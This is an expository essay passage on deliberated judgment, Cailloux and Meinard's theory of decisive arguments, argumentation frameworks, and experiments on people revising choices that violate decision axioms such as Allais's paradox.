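The Supreme Court set aside the decision to end DACA because the Department of Homeland Security had ignored two issues, not because it had chosen wrongly. People can test their own choices similarly by asking whether they would choose the same thing after hearing every argument against it. The answer may be no even if they learn no new facts, as when a colleague persuades Lind that survival is too narrow a measure of success.

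### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described one version of this test in the 1950s. He thought we justify a rule of logic by checking that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by checking that it follows the rules. If a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Rawls applied the method to principles of justice and called its end point reflective equilibrium. People reach it when their principles fit their judgments about particular cases and further considerations no longer change their minds.

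Suppose a transplant doctor thinks a donor heart should go to whoever would live longest with it. She is content to give it to Betty, who would live for 20 years, rather than Alice, who would live for 2. Then she imagines two patients whose survival times would differ by a week. Deciding on that basis seems unfair to her, so she changes her principle and will toss a coin if the difference is less than a year.

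A colleague now describes Carl, Dina and Emil, who would live for 120, 128 and 136 months. The doctor would toss a coin between Carl and Dina, and between Dina and Emil, but would always choose Emil over Carl. She might accept this, or she might replace the coin with a lottery that gives patients better odds the longer they would live. She is in equilibrium once no case or argument leads her to make any more changes.

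Rawls acknowledged that a new argument can upset such an equilibrium. The doctor therefore can't be sure she has reached a lasting one just because nothing has changed her mind lately.

### Decisive arguments

Cailloux and Meinard turn this idea of stability into a formal theory for analysts who advise people on decisions, though they don't claim to capture everything Goodman and Rawls meant. The theory is about which claims people would accept after considering all the arguments, unlike full-information accounts, which are about what people would want if they knew all the facts.

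The theory starts with a topic, T, the set of claims someone wants to make up her mind about. The set S* contains all the arguments that bear on the topic. An argument is anything that can support a claim or undermine that support. On a pragmatic reading, S* contains the arguments available around the time of the decision. On an idealistic reading, it also includes arguments that nobody has discovered yet.

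An argument supports a claim if a person thinks that, if the argument holds, she should accept the claim. One argument trumps another if she thinks it makes the other ineffective. She may change her mind about this, so the theory refers to her perspectives. A perspective is everything that affects how she reacts to arguments at a given moment, including her other thoughts and her mood.

| Notation | Meaning |
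|---|---|
| s ⇝ t | She thinks argument s supports claim t |
| s₂ ▷∃ s₁ | s₂ trumps s₁ in at least one of her perspectives |
| s₂ ⋫∃ s₁ | s₂ fails to trump s₁ in at least one of her perspectives |
| s₂ ▷∀ s₁ | s₂ trumps s₁ in all of her perspectives |
| s₂ ⋫∀ s₁ | s₂ trumps s₁ in none of her perspectives |

An argument s is decisive if no argument in S* ever trumps it, that is, if s′ ⋫∀ s for every s′ in S*. This is stronger than requiring that no argument always trumps it. Suppose someone prefers one plan because it is better on every criterion she has listed, and a friend objects that it is unfair, though fairness wasn't on her list. If the objection trumps her argument only on days when she cares about fairness, her argument isn't decisive, even though the objection doesn't always trump it.

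A claim is justifiable if at least one decisive argument supports it. It is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument always trumps that argument. A claim with no supporting arguments is therefore untenable. The person's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable claims in T. Her own standards determine which arguments are decisive, so an argument can be decisive for her and not for someone else.

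Cailloux and Meinard illustrate this with a person wondering whether it will rain tomorrow.

1. She considers the argument that it will rain because the forecast predicts it. This supports the claim that it will rain.
2. She thinks of an objection, that forecasts are often wrong and so are no basis for a prediction. In at least one perspective this trumps the first argument, which is therefore not decisive.
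3. She hears a reply, that forecasts are often wrong but are right more often than not. This trumps the objection. Suppose nothing ever trumps the reply, so it is decisive. But it doesn't support the claim that it will rain, because it doesn't mention what the forecast predicts.
4. She puts the pieces together. The forecast predicts rain, and although it may be mistaken, forecasts are right more often than wrong, which is reason enough to expect rain.

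The combined argument supports the claim and already answers the objection. If no other argument trumps it, it is decisive, and "it will rain tomorrow" belongs to her deliberated judgment. This is true even if she has only got as far as the objection and would say she doesn't expect rain. Cailloux and Meinard therefore call the claim justifiable rather than justified.

### When opposite claims are both justifiable

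Suppose instead that she reads two forecasts, one predicting rain and the other predicting none, and trusts both equally. Each gives her an argument for its prediction, but neither argument makes the other ineffective. If she has no other information, both arguments are decisive, and her deliberated judgment contains both "it will rain" and "it will not rain".

This means that the arguments don't settle the question, and an honest adviser should tell her so. It doesn't mean that she believes a contradiction. Similarly, the claims that Ana should get the kidney and that Ben should get it may both be justifiable, which is why the hospital tosses a coin.

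Formal theories of argument make a related distinction between arguments that belong to some acceptable set of arguments and those that belong to every one. In an example from *Computing consensus* (Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn, 2014), two arguments attack each other, and a person can reasonably accept either one but not both, so each belongs to some acceptable set but not to all of them. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn add that people who are committed to their side will usually look for a further argument to show that the other side is mistaken, and this may break the tie.

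Two options can also be permissible when the reasons for them are quite different. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Chris Tucker. A child is trapped in a burning building. You could save the child and be severely burned, meet a friend at a café as you promised, or stand and watch. The danger of burns excuses you from going in, so both saving the child and going to the café are permissible. But it doesn't excuse you from keeping your promise, so you may not stand and watch.

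### How to test a model of someone's judgment

An analyst can't observe a deliberated judgment directly. If the analyst asks a client whether one argument trumps another and she says yes, the analyst learns only that it does in her present perspective. To learn that it always does, the analyst would have to question her in every perspective she could have.

Cailloux and Meinard's solution is for the analyst to build and test a model that lists which arguments support which claims and which arguments trump others. In their example, a politician is deciding whether to propose that the state spend more on biodiversity than on foreign relations. A large survey suggests that voters want this.

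| Objection to the survey | Reply |
|---|---|
| It measures preferences much more roughly than standard economic methods | People rarely make decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences really are rough |
| Biodiversity is too abstract to value | Abstract ideas matter to many people when they decide |

The analyst first asks the politician whether the survey supports the proposal. If she says yes, the analyst asks whether each objection trumps that argument. Whenever she says it does, the analyst asks whether the reply trumps the objection. The model passes if she accepts a reply to every objection that she thinks succeeds. If the model rejects a claim, the analyst has to answer every argument for the claim with an objection the politician accepts. A model that passes all these checks is operationally valid.

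The politician can answer each of these questions from her current perspective. But even after going through the whole table, she could change her mind tomorrow or when she hears an objection the table doesn't include. Cailloux and Meinard therefore prove a theorem about when the test is reliable. Under four conditions, every claim in the topic is either justifiable or untenable, some operationally valid model exists, and any such model identifies the person's deliberated judgment exactly.

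### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Answerability requires that if one argument sometimes trumps another and sometimes doesn't, a further argument trumps the first in at least one perspective. People should change their minds about an objection only if there is something to say against it. Suppose that when someone is in a bad mood, he thinks "it's too far to walk" defeats every argument for visiting a museum, but when he is in a good mood, he doesn't. If he has never accepted any argument against the objection, he fails the condition.

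Closure under reinstatement is the step from the forecast to the combined argument. It requires that if an objection trumps an argument, but a decisive reply always trumps the objection, then another argument can replace the original. The replacement must do everything the original did, without being open to that objection or to any new ones.

Cailloux and Meinard don't give an example of this condition failing, but it could fail in a job interview. An applicant offers her five years of experience as a reason to hire her. The interviewer objects that she lost her last job, and accepts her reply that the whole company closed. But if she had mentioned all of this at the start, he would have wondered why she was making excuses before anyone had asked. Her argument is open to his original objection if it leaves out the lost job, and makes him suspicious if it includes it. People do react this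 way, though we could call the interviewer irrational because he accepts every part of the combined argument.

Bounded width requires that no argument has infinitely many objections that trump it. Suppose an insurer sets a limit of $90,000 per heart attack prevented. Someone may object that the limit is arbitrary because $90,001 would do as well, then repeat the objection with $90,000.50 and every other nearby amount. If each version counts as a separate argument and trumps the insurer's reason for its limit, bounded width fails.

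Bounded length rules out endless chains in which each argument trumps the next, including circles. The driver who kept trading cars may be in such a circle. The speed of car B trumps the beauty of car A, the safety of car C trumps the speed of B, and the beauty of A trumps the safety of C. If these are the only arguments, none is decisive. Buying A, B or C is then not justifiable, but it isn't untenable either, because no decisive argument defeats it.

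The proof shows why the theorem needs all four conditions. Because chains of objections must end, some arguments face no objections, and these are decisive. Answerability ensures that if a decisive argument trumps another argument once, it always does. If every objection to an argument has a decisive reply, adding those replies to the argument one at a time removes at least one objection at each step. If the argument had only finitely many objections, it ends up with none and is decisive.

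### Working with fewer arguments

Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic". In the biodiversity example, the analyst would also have to assume that no argument outside the table could trump one inside it, but even a slightly reworded version of the first objection would trump one.

They therefore prove a second theorem, in which the analyst needs only a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. Every argument outside the set must be unnecessary. An argument is unnecessary if one in the set trumps it and no decisive argument in the set defeats the trumping argument. It is also unnecessary if undefeated arguments in the set have the same effect. For example, a reworded objection to the survey is unnecessary because the existing reply trumps it too.

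The four conditions now apply mainly to this smaller set:

- Only objections in the set have to satisfy answerability, so the person can have moods about the rest.
- The set has to contain the combined arguments that closure under reinstatement requires.
- An argument can have infinitely many objections if a limited number of replies answers them all. The insurer could reply to every nearby amount that any limit has close neighbors and it has to pick one.
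- Circles are harmless if they involve only arguments outside the set. Chains that keep returning to arguments inside it must still end within a fixed number of steps.

The second theorem also helps when new arguments turn up. Suppose a critic publishes another attack on the survey after the analyst has given advice. If the analyst can show that the set still covers the topic with the new argument included, and still meets the other conditions, the advice stands and the analyst doesn't need to test the model again. If the attack raises a problem that nothing in the set answers, the analyst has to start asking questions again.

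Showing that a set covers the topic is much harder. Cailloux and Meinard suggest treating their conditions as axioms about reasoning, as hypotheses to test on people, or as rules that the client agrees to follow. For example, a client could promise not to let her mood change her mind. If she later regrets the promise, the process fails.

Asking questions can also change the answers. *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (Cailloux, 2023) presents a revised theory in which a person's choice can depend on which arguments they have heard and in what order. One example is about "flipped" classrooms, in which students study the material before class. A teacher called Olivier favors them if he hears argument a₁ and then a₂, but not if he hears a₂ first. The analyst can observe only one of these reactions, because Olivier can't unhear an argument.

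In this version, an argument is decisive for an option if the person chooses that option whenever the argument is one of the last two they heard. Nobody can have decisive arguments for two different options, because hearing one right after the other would require them to choose both. The person with two equally good forecasts would have to count as having no preference, or no deliberated preference.

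Cailloux shows that, if there are at least two arguments, no observations can verify a theory that uses people's reactions to determine what they deliberately prefer. A decisive argument has to work after every possible sequence of arguments, and we can observe only some of those sequences. We may still be able to refute a theory. For example, if one teacher rejects flipped classrooms after hearing a₁, that disproves the claim that everyone favors them after a₁. But we can't refute the claim that Olivier would favor them after hearing either a₁ alone or a₂ alone, because we would have to see both fail, and he can hear only one of them first.

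### Convincing others and being convinced

So far, an argument only had to convince the person making the decision. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two standards that involve other people. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince that person that it is wrong.

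The difference matters most when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose someone is organising a concert, and forecasters put the chance of rain anywhere from 30% to 60%.

| Where to hold it | Value if dry | Value if it rains | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Indoors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| In a tent | 80 | 60 | 74 | 68 |

The tent is better than either alternative at every probability in the range, so the organiser can prove to any of the forecasters that it is the right choice. If no tent is available, the organiser still has to choose between outdoors and indoors, but can't prove to every forecaster that either is right. Going outdoors is better if the chance of rain is 30%, and staying indoors is better if it is 60%.

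Gilboa and colleagues show that, under certain axioms, a person will fill such gaps by comparing each option's worst expected value. This is 40 for outdoors and 50 for indoors, so the organiser will go indoors. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) links this rule to the precautionary principle.

One of the axioms, consistency, requires that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. This is hard to deny, since if someone can be convinced that the tent is better, it should also be possible to convince them that rejecting it is wrong. Another axiom, caution, requires the person to choose a certain result over an uncertain one unless there is a proof that the uncertain one is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this is much more demanding. It means that one pessimistic forecaster is enough to move the concert indoors, however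 many others disagree. If the forecasts had ranged only from 30% to 45%, going outdoors would have been worth at least 55 and the organiser would have chosen it.

The two standards also treat the independence axiom differently. Suppose a deck contains red and black cards in unknown proportions. One ticket wins if the next card is red, and another wins if it is black. A woman says she is indifferent between the tickets, but she would rather have a fair coin decide which one she gets than take the red one, because the coin gives her exactly a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the proportions in the deck. This violates independence in the same way as Diamond's coin toss. Gilboa and colleagues think she need not be embarrassed when someone points this out. They therefore require independence for objective rationality, but only a weaker version for subjective rationality.

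They treat this as a suggestion, because which axioms convince people is an empirical question whose answer may vary with culture and personality. They also concede that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because their standard is about convincing people, not being right.

A choice needs less support to be subjectively rational than a claim needs to be justifiable. The organiser's choice to go indoors is subjectively rational as long as nobody can show that it is a mistake, even if the organiser has no good argument for it. The claim "go indoors" is justifiable only if some decisive argument supports it. Objective rationality is stricter in another way, because the argument must satisfy other people as well as the organiser.

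### Which missing information matters

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied how conclusions hold up when information is missing. In *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias explain that classical logic is a poor guide in such cases because a valid conclusion still follows however many premises we add. But in daily life, we conclude that Tweety flies because it is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin.

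Many of these researchers represent a dispute as a network of arguments that attack one another. As Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022) explain in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, a set of arguments is acceptable in a basic sense if its members don't attack each other and, whenever an argument attacks one of them, a member attacks it back. The network specifies which arguments attack which, whereas Cailloux and Meinard ask the client which arguments defeat which.

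Some of the arguments or attacks may be uncertain. In *Stability and Relevance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Odekerken, Borg and Bex call an argument stable if its status stays the same however the uncertain parts turn out. If it isn't stable, they ask which uncertain parts are relevant, meaning that investigating them could help make it stable.

Suppose the police suspect an online seller of fraud because a buyer paid and received nothing. They don't yet know whether the seller's neighbor will say he saw her post the parcel, or whether he was abroad that day. His statement would defeat the case against her, but if he was abroad, that would defeat his statement.

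| Neighbor says he saw her post it | Neighbor was abroad | Case against the seller |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stands |
| No | Yes | Stands |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | Stands |

The case isn't stable, because it fails in one row. Both questions are relevant. If travel records show that the neighbor was abroad, the case stands whatever he says, and the police don't need to interview him. If he was at home, they have to interview him. Whether the seller owns a car is also unknown, but it isn't relevant because it wouldn't affect any of these arguments.

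Relevance in this sense resembles the value of information, but it ignores how likely each answer is and what it takes to get it. The network therefore shows which questions might matter, but not which to ask first. For example, if there is only one chance in a thousand that the neighbor was abroad, and the records take a month to arrive, the police should talk to him first.

Larger cases need a computer, since 20 uncertain arguments can turn out in over a million ways. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues studied a more detailed network, based on how the Netherlands Police use such systems in criminal investigations. They proved that deciding whether a conclusion is stable is hard in the worst case, and that finding out what is relevant is considerably harder. Showing that a case is stable requires ruling out every row where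 it fails, while a single such row is enough to show that it is unstable. Even so, their programs ran fast enough on real data for online use.

A conclusion that is stable under the listed uncertainties can still be overturned by one that isn't on the list. For example, the case against the seller can be stable but wrong if nobody has considered that the courier might have stolen the parcel.

### Arguments that nobody has thought of

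Cailloux and Meinard's theory has the same weakness, as their own example shows. They suppose that nothing trumps the argument that forecasts are right more often than wrong. But the person might live in a desert where it rains on 10 days in 1,000, with a forecast that is right on 90% of wet days and 90% of dry days. The forecast would correctly predict rain on 9 days and wrongly predict it on 99. It would be right on 900 of the 1,000 days, but when it predicted rain, the chance of rain would be only 8% (9/108).

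If this calculation would convince her, then her argument for expecting rain was never decisive on the idealistic reading of S*. On the pragmatic reading, it was decisive until somebody around her thought of the calculation. The idealistic reading gives the better verdict, but nobody can apply it, because that would require checking an argument against objections that no one has thought of yet. The pragmatic reading is usable, but it makes a claim easier to justify where people know less.

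An analyst can reply that a claim to have covered the topic is like a scientific hypothesis, in that nobody can prove it but anyone can refute it with an argument that changes the client's mind. This is reasonable if someone is actually trying to refute the claim. Meinard and Tsoukiàs require such a search for counter-arguments before they call advice legitimate, and the theory of deliberated judgment needs it just as much.

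### Bad arguments that convince people

Searching for objections won't help a person who can't recognize a good one. For example, a man might believe that tails is due after six heads, and still believe it after someone explains that past tosses don't affect the next one and shows him the results of 10,000 tosses. If no other argument would change his mind, his reason for betting on tails is decisive and "bet on tails" is part of his deliberated judgment. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised this problem for Goodman in 1980, arguing that some people would still accept the gambler's fallacy after careful reflection.

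The theory is much harder to satisfy than a test of whether a clever speaker can convince someone once, because a decisive argument has to survive every objection in every perspective. Few fallacies would survive a patient explanation, a demonstration and a losing streak. But the theory doesn't exclude the stubborn man, and we don't need his agreement on a factual question like this one, because tails has a 50% chance whether or not he accepts it.

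Vague arguments may also survive too easily. "I just like it better" is hard to defeat. It shouldn't be defeated when someone is choosing between a beer and a milkshake, but it is a much worse reason for a manager to give for hiring one applicant over another. If the manager never accepts an objection to it, the theory treats both cases alike.

People can have poor values as well as poor logic. A landlord who doesn't care what happens to his tenants might agree with an analyst that evicting a family in winter will make their child ill, but not see why that counts against evicting them. The eviction may then be justifiable by his standards. Richard Brandt had a similar worry about reflective equilibrium, that someone who starts with prejudices may only end up with prejudices that fit together.

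Cailloux and Meinard accept that their approach depends on a commitment to non-paternalism, meaning that the adviser doesn't impose outside standards on the client. This commitment is easiest to defend when only the client will live with the result, as in their example of a man deciding which vegetables to grow. The landlord's decision affects other people, so objecting on their behalf isn't paternalism. His deliberated judgment is the one he would stand by, but the family can still have a decisive complaint by their own standards.

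Objective rationality would partly fix this by requiring him to convince others, but how well it works depends on whom he has to convince. Landlords who share his attitude may find his argument excellent. Including the tenants helps, but their objections may not convince the landlords, and then the arguments alone won't produce agreement.

### Why justification is provisional

A choice can be justified even though a new argument can always appear. Ouerdane and colleagues point out that we lack the time and mental capacity to consider everything relevant before we decide, so we draw conclusions from what we have and remain free to change them.

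A new argument, like a new fact, can change what someone should do next without showing that their last choice was wrong. But people can sometimes work out an argument from what they already know. Lind could not have discovered the allergy just by thinking, but the woman in the desert could have done the calculation at home if she already knew how often it rained and how often forecasts were right.

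In one sense, the argument was available to her all along. But if we held people responsible for every argument they could have worked out from what they knew, we would have to blame a mathematician for not proving a theorem earlier.

It makes more sense to judge missed arguments as we judge missing evidence, by how hard they were to find and how much depended on them. We can criticize an insurer that refused to cover clopidogrel without considering patients who can't take aspirin, even if it knew such patients existed but never made the connection. We should be slower to blame someone in 1700 for trusting the desert forecast, because Thomas Bayes's work on probability wasn't published until 1763.

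## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices

Even experts miss arguments they could have worked out for themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice partly on a form of independence he called the sure-thing principle. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers violated the principle.

In a 1954 book, Savage used the following gambles to explain how he had changed his mind. In each, a person draws one of a hundred tickets.

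| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

At first Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, since gamble 1 would make him rich for certain. He also preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. Then he set out the gambles by ticket, as in the table. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble in a pair he chooses, so he looked only at the other 11. For those tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 for certain and 10 chances in 11 of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

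He compared himself to a man buying a car for a little over $2,000 who is tempted to add a radio because $94 seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $94 for a radio.

The table shows that Savage's two preferences conflict, but not which one he should give up. He could also have restored consistency by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Allais would have told him to keep both preferences because gamble 1 offers certainty. Savage also had more reason than most people to side with the principle, since it was his own.

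### Arguments for and against the principle

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would respond as Savage had. They asked 29 people to choose between gambles like Allais's. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's preferences. When everyone chose again, Allais's pattern was still the most common. But the money was imaginary, and 29 people are too few to tell how persuasive each argument was.

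The economists Humphrey and Kruse published a larger version in 2024, with 147 people and real payments. As before, each person read the argument against the choice they had made.

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched to the pattern it defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | For Allais's pattern | 87 | 31 (36%) |
| Violated the principle | For the principle | 60 | 32 (53%) |

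Two more of the 87 switched to violating the principle in the opposite direction from Allais. The number of people who violated it therefore rose from 60 to 61.

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, but fewer people read it. If 118 of the 147 people had violated the principle at first, the same rates of switching would have reduced that number to about 66. The number of people who violate the principle after such an experiment therefore depends partly on how many violated it at first.

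The direction of the violations changed more than the total. Before the arguments, violations were split about evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, as we would expect if many of the violators were choosing carelessly. Afterwards, 50 people had Allais's pattern and only 11 had the opposite one. Most of the people who started with the opposite pattern, for which nobody has a good argument, gave it up. Reconsidering seems to have removed violations that people couldn't defend and added some that they could.

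### Paying people to endorse an axiom

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which axioms they wanted to follow. They later showed participants where their choices had broken those axioms.

Nielsen and Rehbeck gave endorsement consequences by letting people hand over a decision. For transitivity, participants knew that they might later choose between lotteries A and B, and between B and C. If they endorsed the axiom and then chose A over B and B over C, the researchers would choose A over C for them. If they didn't endorse it, they would choose between A and C themselves. They had to decide whether to endorse the axiom without seeing the lotteries, which could pay anything from $0 to $30. At the end, the researchers paid them for one randomly selected decision.

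About 85% of participants endorsed each of six axioms. Some people might have endorsed any rule to save effort or please the researchers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom as a control. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 11% endorsed these opposites.

Participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Those who had endorsed an axiom violated it no less often than those who hadn't (30% versus 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance).

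In the last stage, participants saw each axiom they had endorsed next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way, except for the few in which people did both or made a change that left them inconsistent.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed lottery choice | Dropped axiom | Kept both |
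|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Pick A if, for every amount, it is at least as likely as B to pay more than that | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C picks A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery doesn't change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
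| Branch independence | Changing a part that A and B share doesn't change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same pair returns | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The first axiom is about one person's choices and is different from Arrow's condition of the same name.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a lottery choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit an axiom they still endorse. By that standard, 47% of the 468 conflicts came from mistaken lottery choices. Dominance accounted for 194 of the conflicts because it had more questions and more violations than most other axioms. Weighting each axiom equally would raise the share from mistaken choices to 57%. Branch independence is the axiom people violate in Allais's gambles, since the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. But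 it had only one question and 22 conflicts, so the study provides little evidence about his case.

More than a third of conflicts ended with people keeping both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Some probably did this because they were tired. In a version where declining an axiom cost $1, people kept both in 33% of their first conflicts and 65% of their last. Others may have seen the axiom as a good rule with exceptions. Someone who believes in keeping promises can break one to take a neighbor to hospital and see no need to give up either the rule or the decision.

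### Which axioms people return to

To tell whether people care about an axiom or just like to obey rules, we have to compare it with its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this for the independence axiom in an online experiment with 500 people. Three-quarters endorsed independence and one-quarter its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. So revising a choice doesn't by itself show that people saw violating independence as an error.

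Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, correcting for the fact that many of the conflicts came from the same people. Irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only axioms for which participants were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite.

For some of the other axioms, the data are too limited to show there was no difference. People changed their lottery choices in 79% of conflicts with consistency and 43% of conflicts with its opposite, but the second figure comes from only 7 conflicts. The evidence on independence is much better, because the online experiment had 471 conflicts with the axiom and 216 with its opposite.

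Bayle and his colleagues then ran a new, preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. It confirmed Nielsen and Rehbeck's three main results, though the effects were smaller. People preferred the axiom to its opposite, violated it about as often whether or not they had endorsed it, and were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to notice violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. The results for dominance fit this explanation well. Dominance was the most popular axiom, with 90% support, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer a lottery with worse chances. Yet people changed their choices in only 29% of conflicts with it. They may have liked the rule but not seen how it applied to the lotteries.

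### Choosing investments for retirement

If complexity is the obstacle, people should revise more when they can easily see what an axiom requires. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball divided the independence axiom into six simple conditions and tested them on 596 Cornell students. The students made hypothetical investments that determined how much money they would have available to spend each year from age 65.

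One condition is that it doesn't matter whether a risk comes in one stage or two. A 50% chance of facing a 50% chance of a poor retirement is a 25% chance of a poor retirement, so someone who accepts the risk when an adviser describes it one way should accept it when it's described the other way. About 26% of the students who attended both sessions of the experiment at first gave different answers to the two descriptions. Benjamin and his colleagues showed students their differing answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both questions or different ones. Students could then change either answer, both or neither.

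The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later became much more consistent. They were inconsistent in 22.4% of possible cases at first and 8.4% by the end of the second session. The share of possible cycles in their preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Their answers also became less erratic, but the students showed no sign of becoming more or less cautious overall.

For one of the six conditions, however, Benjamin and colleagues found no fall in violations during either session. Roughly, this condition requires people to ignore what they would have received if events had gone differently. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a woman gets a fixed pension or a choice between two investments. The size of the pension shouldn't affect which investment she chooses, because she will choose only if she doesn't get the pension.

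The exception resembles Allais's problem, with the pension in place of tickets 12 to 100. It also suggests that complexity is only part of the explanation, since the researchers had tried to make every condition easy to understand. Many people may care about what they could have had, even after someone points out that it won't affect what they get.

### Violating an axiom on purpose

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate violations using lotteries that give people a reason to break an axiom. In the following example, a computer picks a number from 1 to 100.

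| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance requires people to choose the first. But someone who chooses the first and sees the number 90 will get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30. Someone who chooses the second can miss out on at most €21. A person who dreads large regrets might therefore choose the second, and in an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people did.

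Herweg and colleagues kept Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but left out the control axioms, because an absurd rule might make the one next to it look better. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also let everyone review all their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's last stage had left out people who had not endorsed an axiom.

They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. They tested four axioms, so each participant provided four cases. About 60% of cases had no violation, and another 25% had a violation that they could classify. Nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but not for dominance.

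They could classify only about half of the participants individually. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one intentionally. That last group is about a quarter of all participants, so the results don't show that most people reject the axioms.

"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. Participants endorsed an axiom by letting it determine their choices, but someone who accepts transitivity may still prefer to choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that in their own experiment, people who expected to follow an axiom anyway had little reason to hand over the decision. A participant who liked making choices, violated an axiom without noticing and then clicked through the last stage would count as violating it intentionally. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the people most likely to object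 to an axiom.

The different lotteries probably explain more of the difference in results than the different ways of counting do. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries where an axiom conflicts with the wish to avoid regret. In an earlier version of the same paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report that their findings hold when they analyse their data in Nielsen and Rehbeck's way. Both teams picked questions that would produce violations, so neither study can show what share of violations in ordinary life are mistakes.

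In all the experiments, some people change their choices to fit an axiom and others knowingly don't. Which group is larger varies between experiments, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether people have a reason for the violation. Hardly anyone can say why the presence of lottery C should make B better than A, and people usually correct that choice. Allais's preferences and the wish to avoid regret are easier to defend, and many people stand by them. Herweg and colleagues report that participants in an experiment Humphrey and Kruse published in 2025 also often kept choices that violated an axiom because they found them reasonable in the circumstances.

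### Other reasons to change a choice

Someone who changes a choice after seeing a conflict may have recognised an error, but they may also want to look consistent or believe that the researchers want a change. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed violations with his participants in person, and it would have been awkward to keep disagreeing with him.

Real payments reduce this pressure because people can lose money by choosing a lottery only for show, although not much when the prizes are small. Giving people more than one way to resolve a conflict also helps. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could become consistent by dropping the axiom, so a wish to look consistent doesn't explain why they changed their lottery choices more than three times as often as they dropped it. A wish to obey rules might explain this, but then people should have treated the control axioms the same way.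 When people resolved a conflict by changing only their lottery choices or only the rule, they kept the axiom 79% of the time and the control axiom 36% of the time. The second figure suggests that some people do follow a rule simply because it is presented to them.

As another control, Benjamin and colleagues invited students about half the time to reconsider answers that were already consistent. Students who attended both sessions changed those answers only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent answers, so they clearly weren't changing answers just because someone asked. But this control can't rule out a wish to look consistent, because students with that wish would also keep their consistent answers. The condition about what might have been is better evidence, since a general wish to look consistent should have reduced violations of that condition too.

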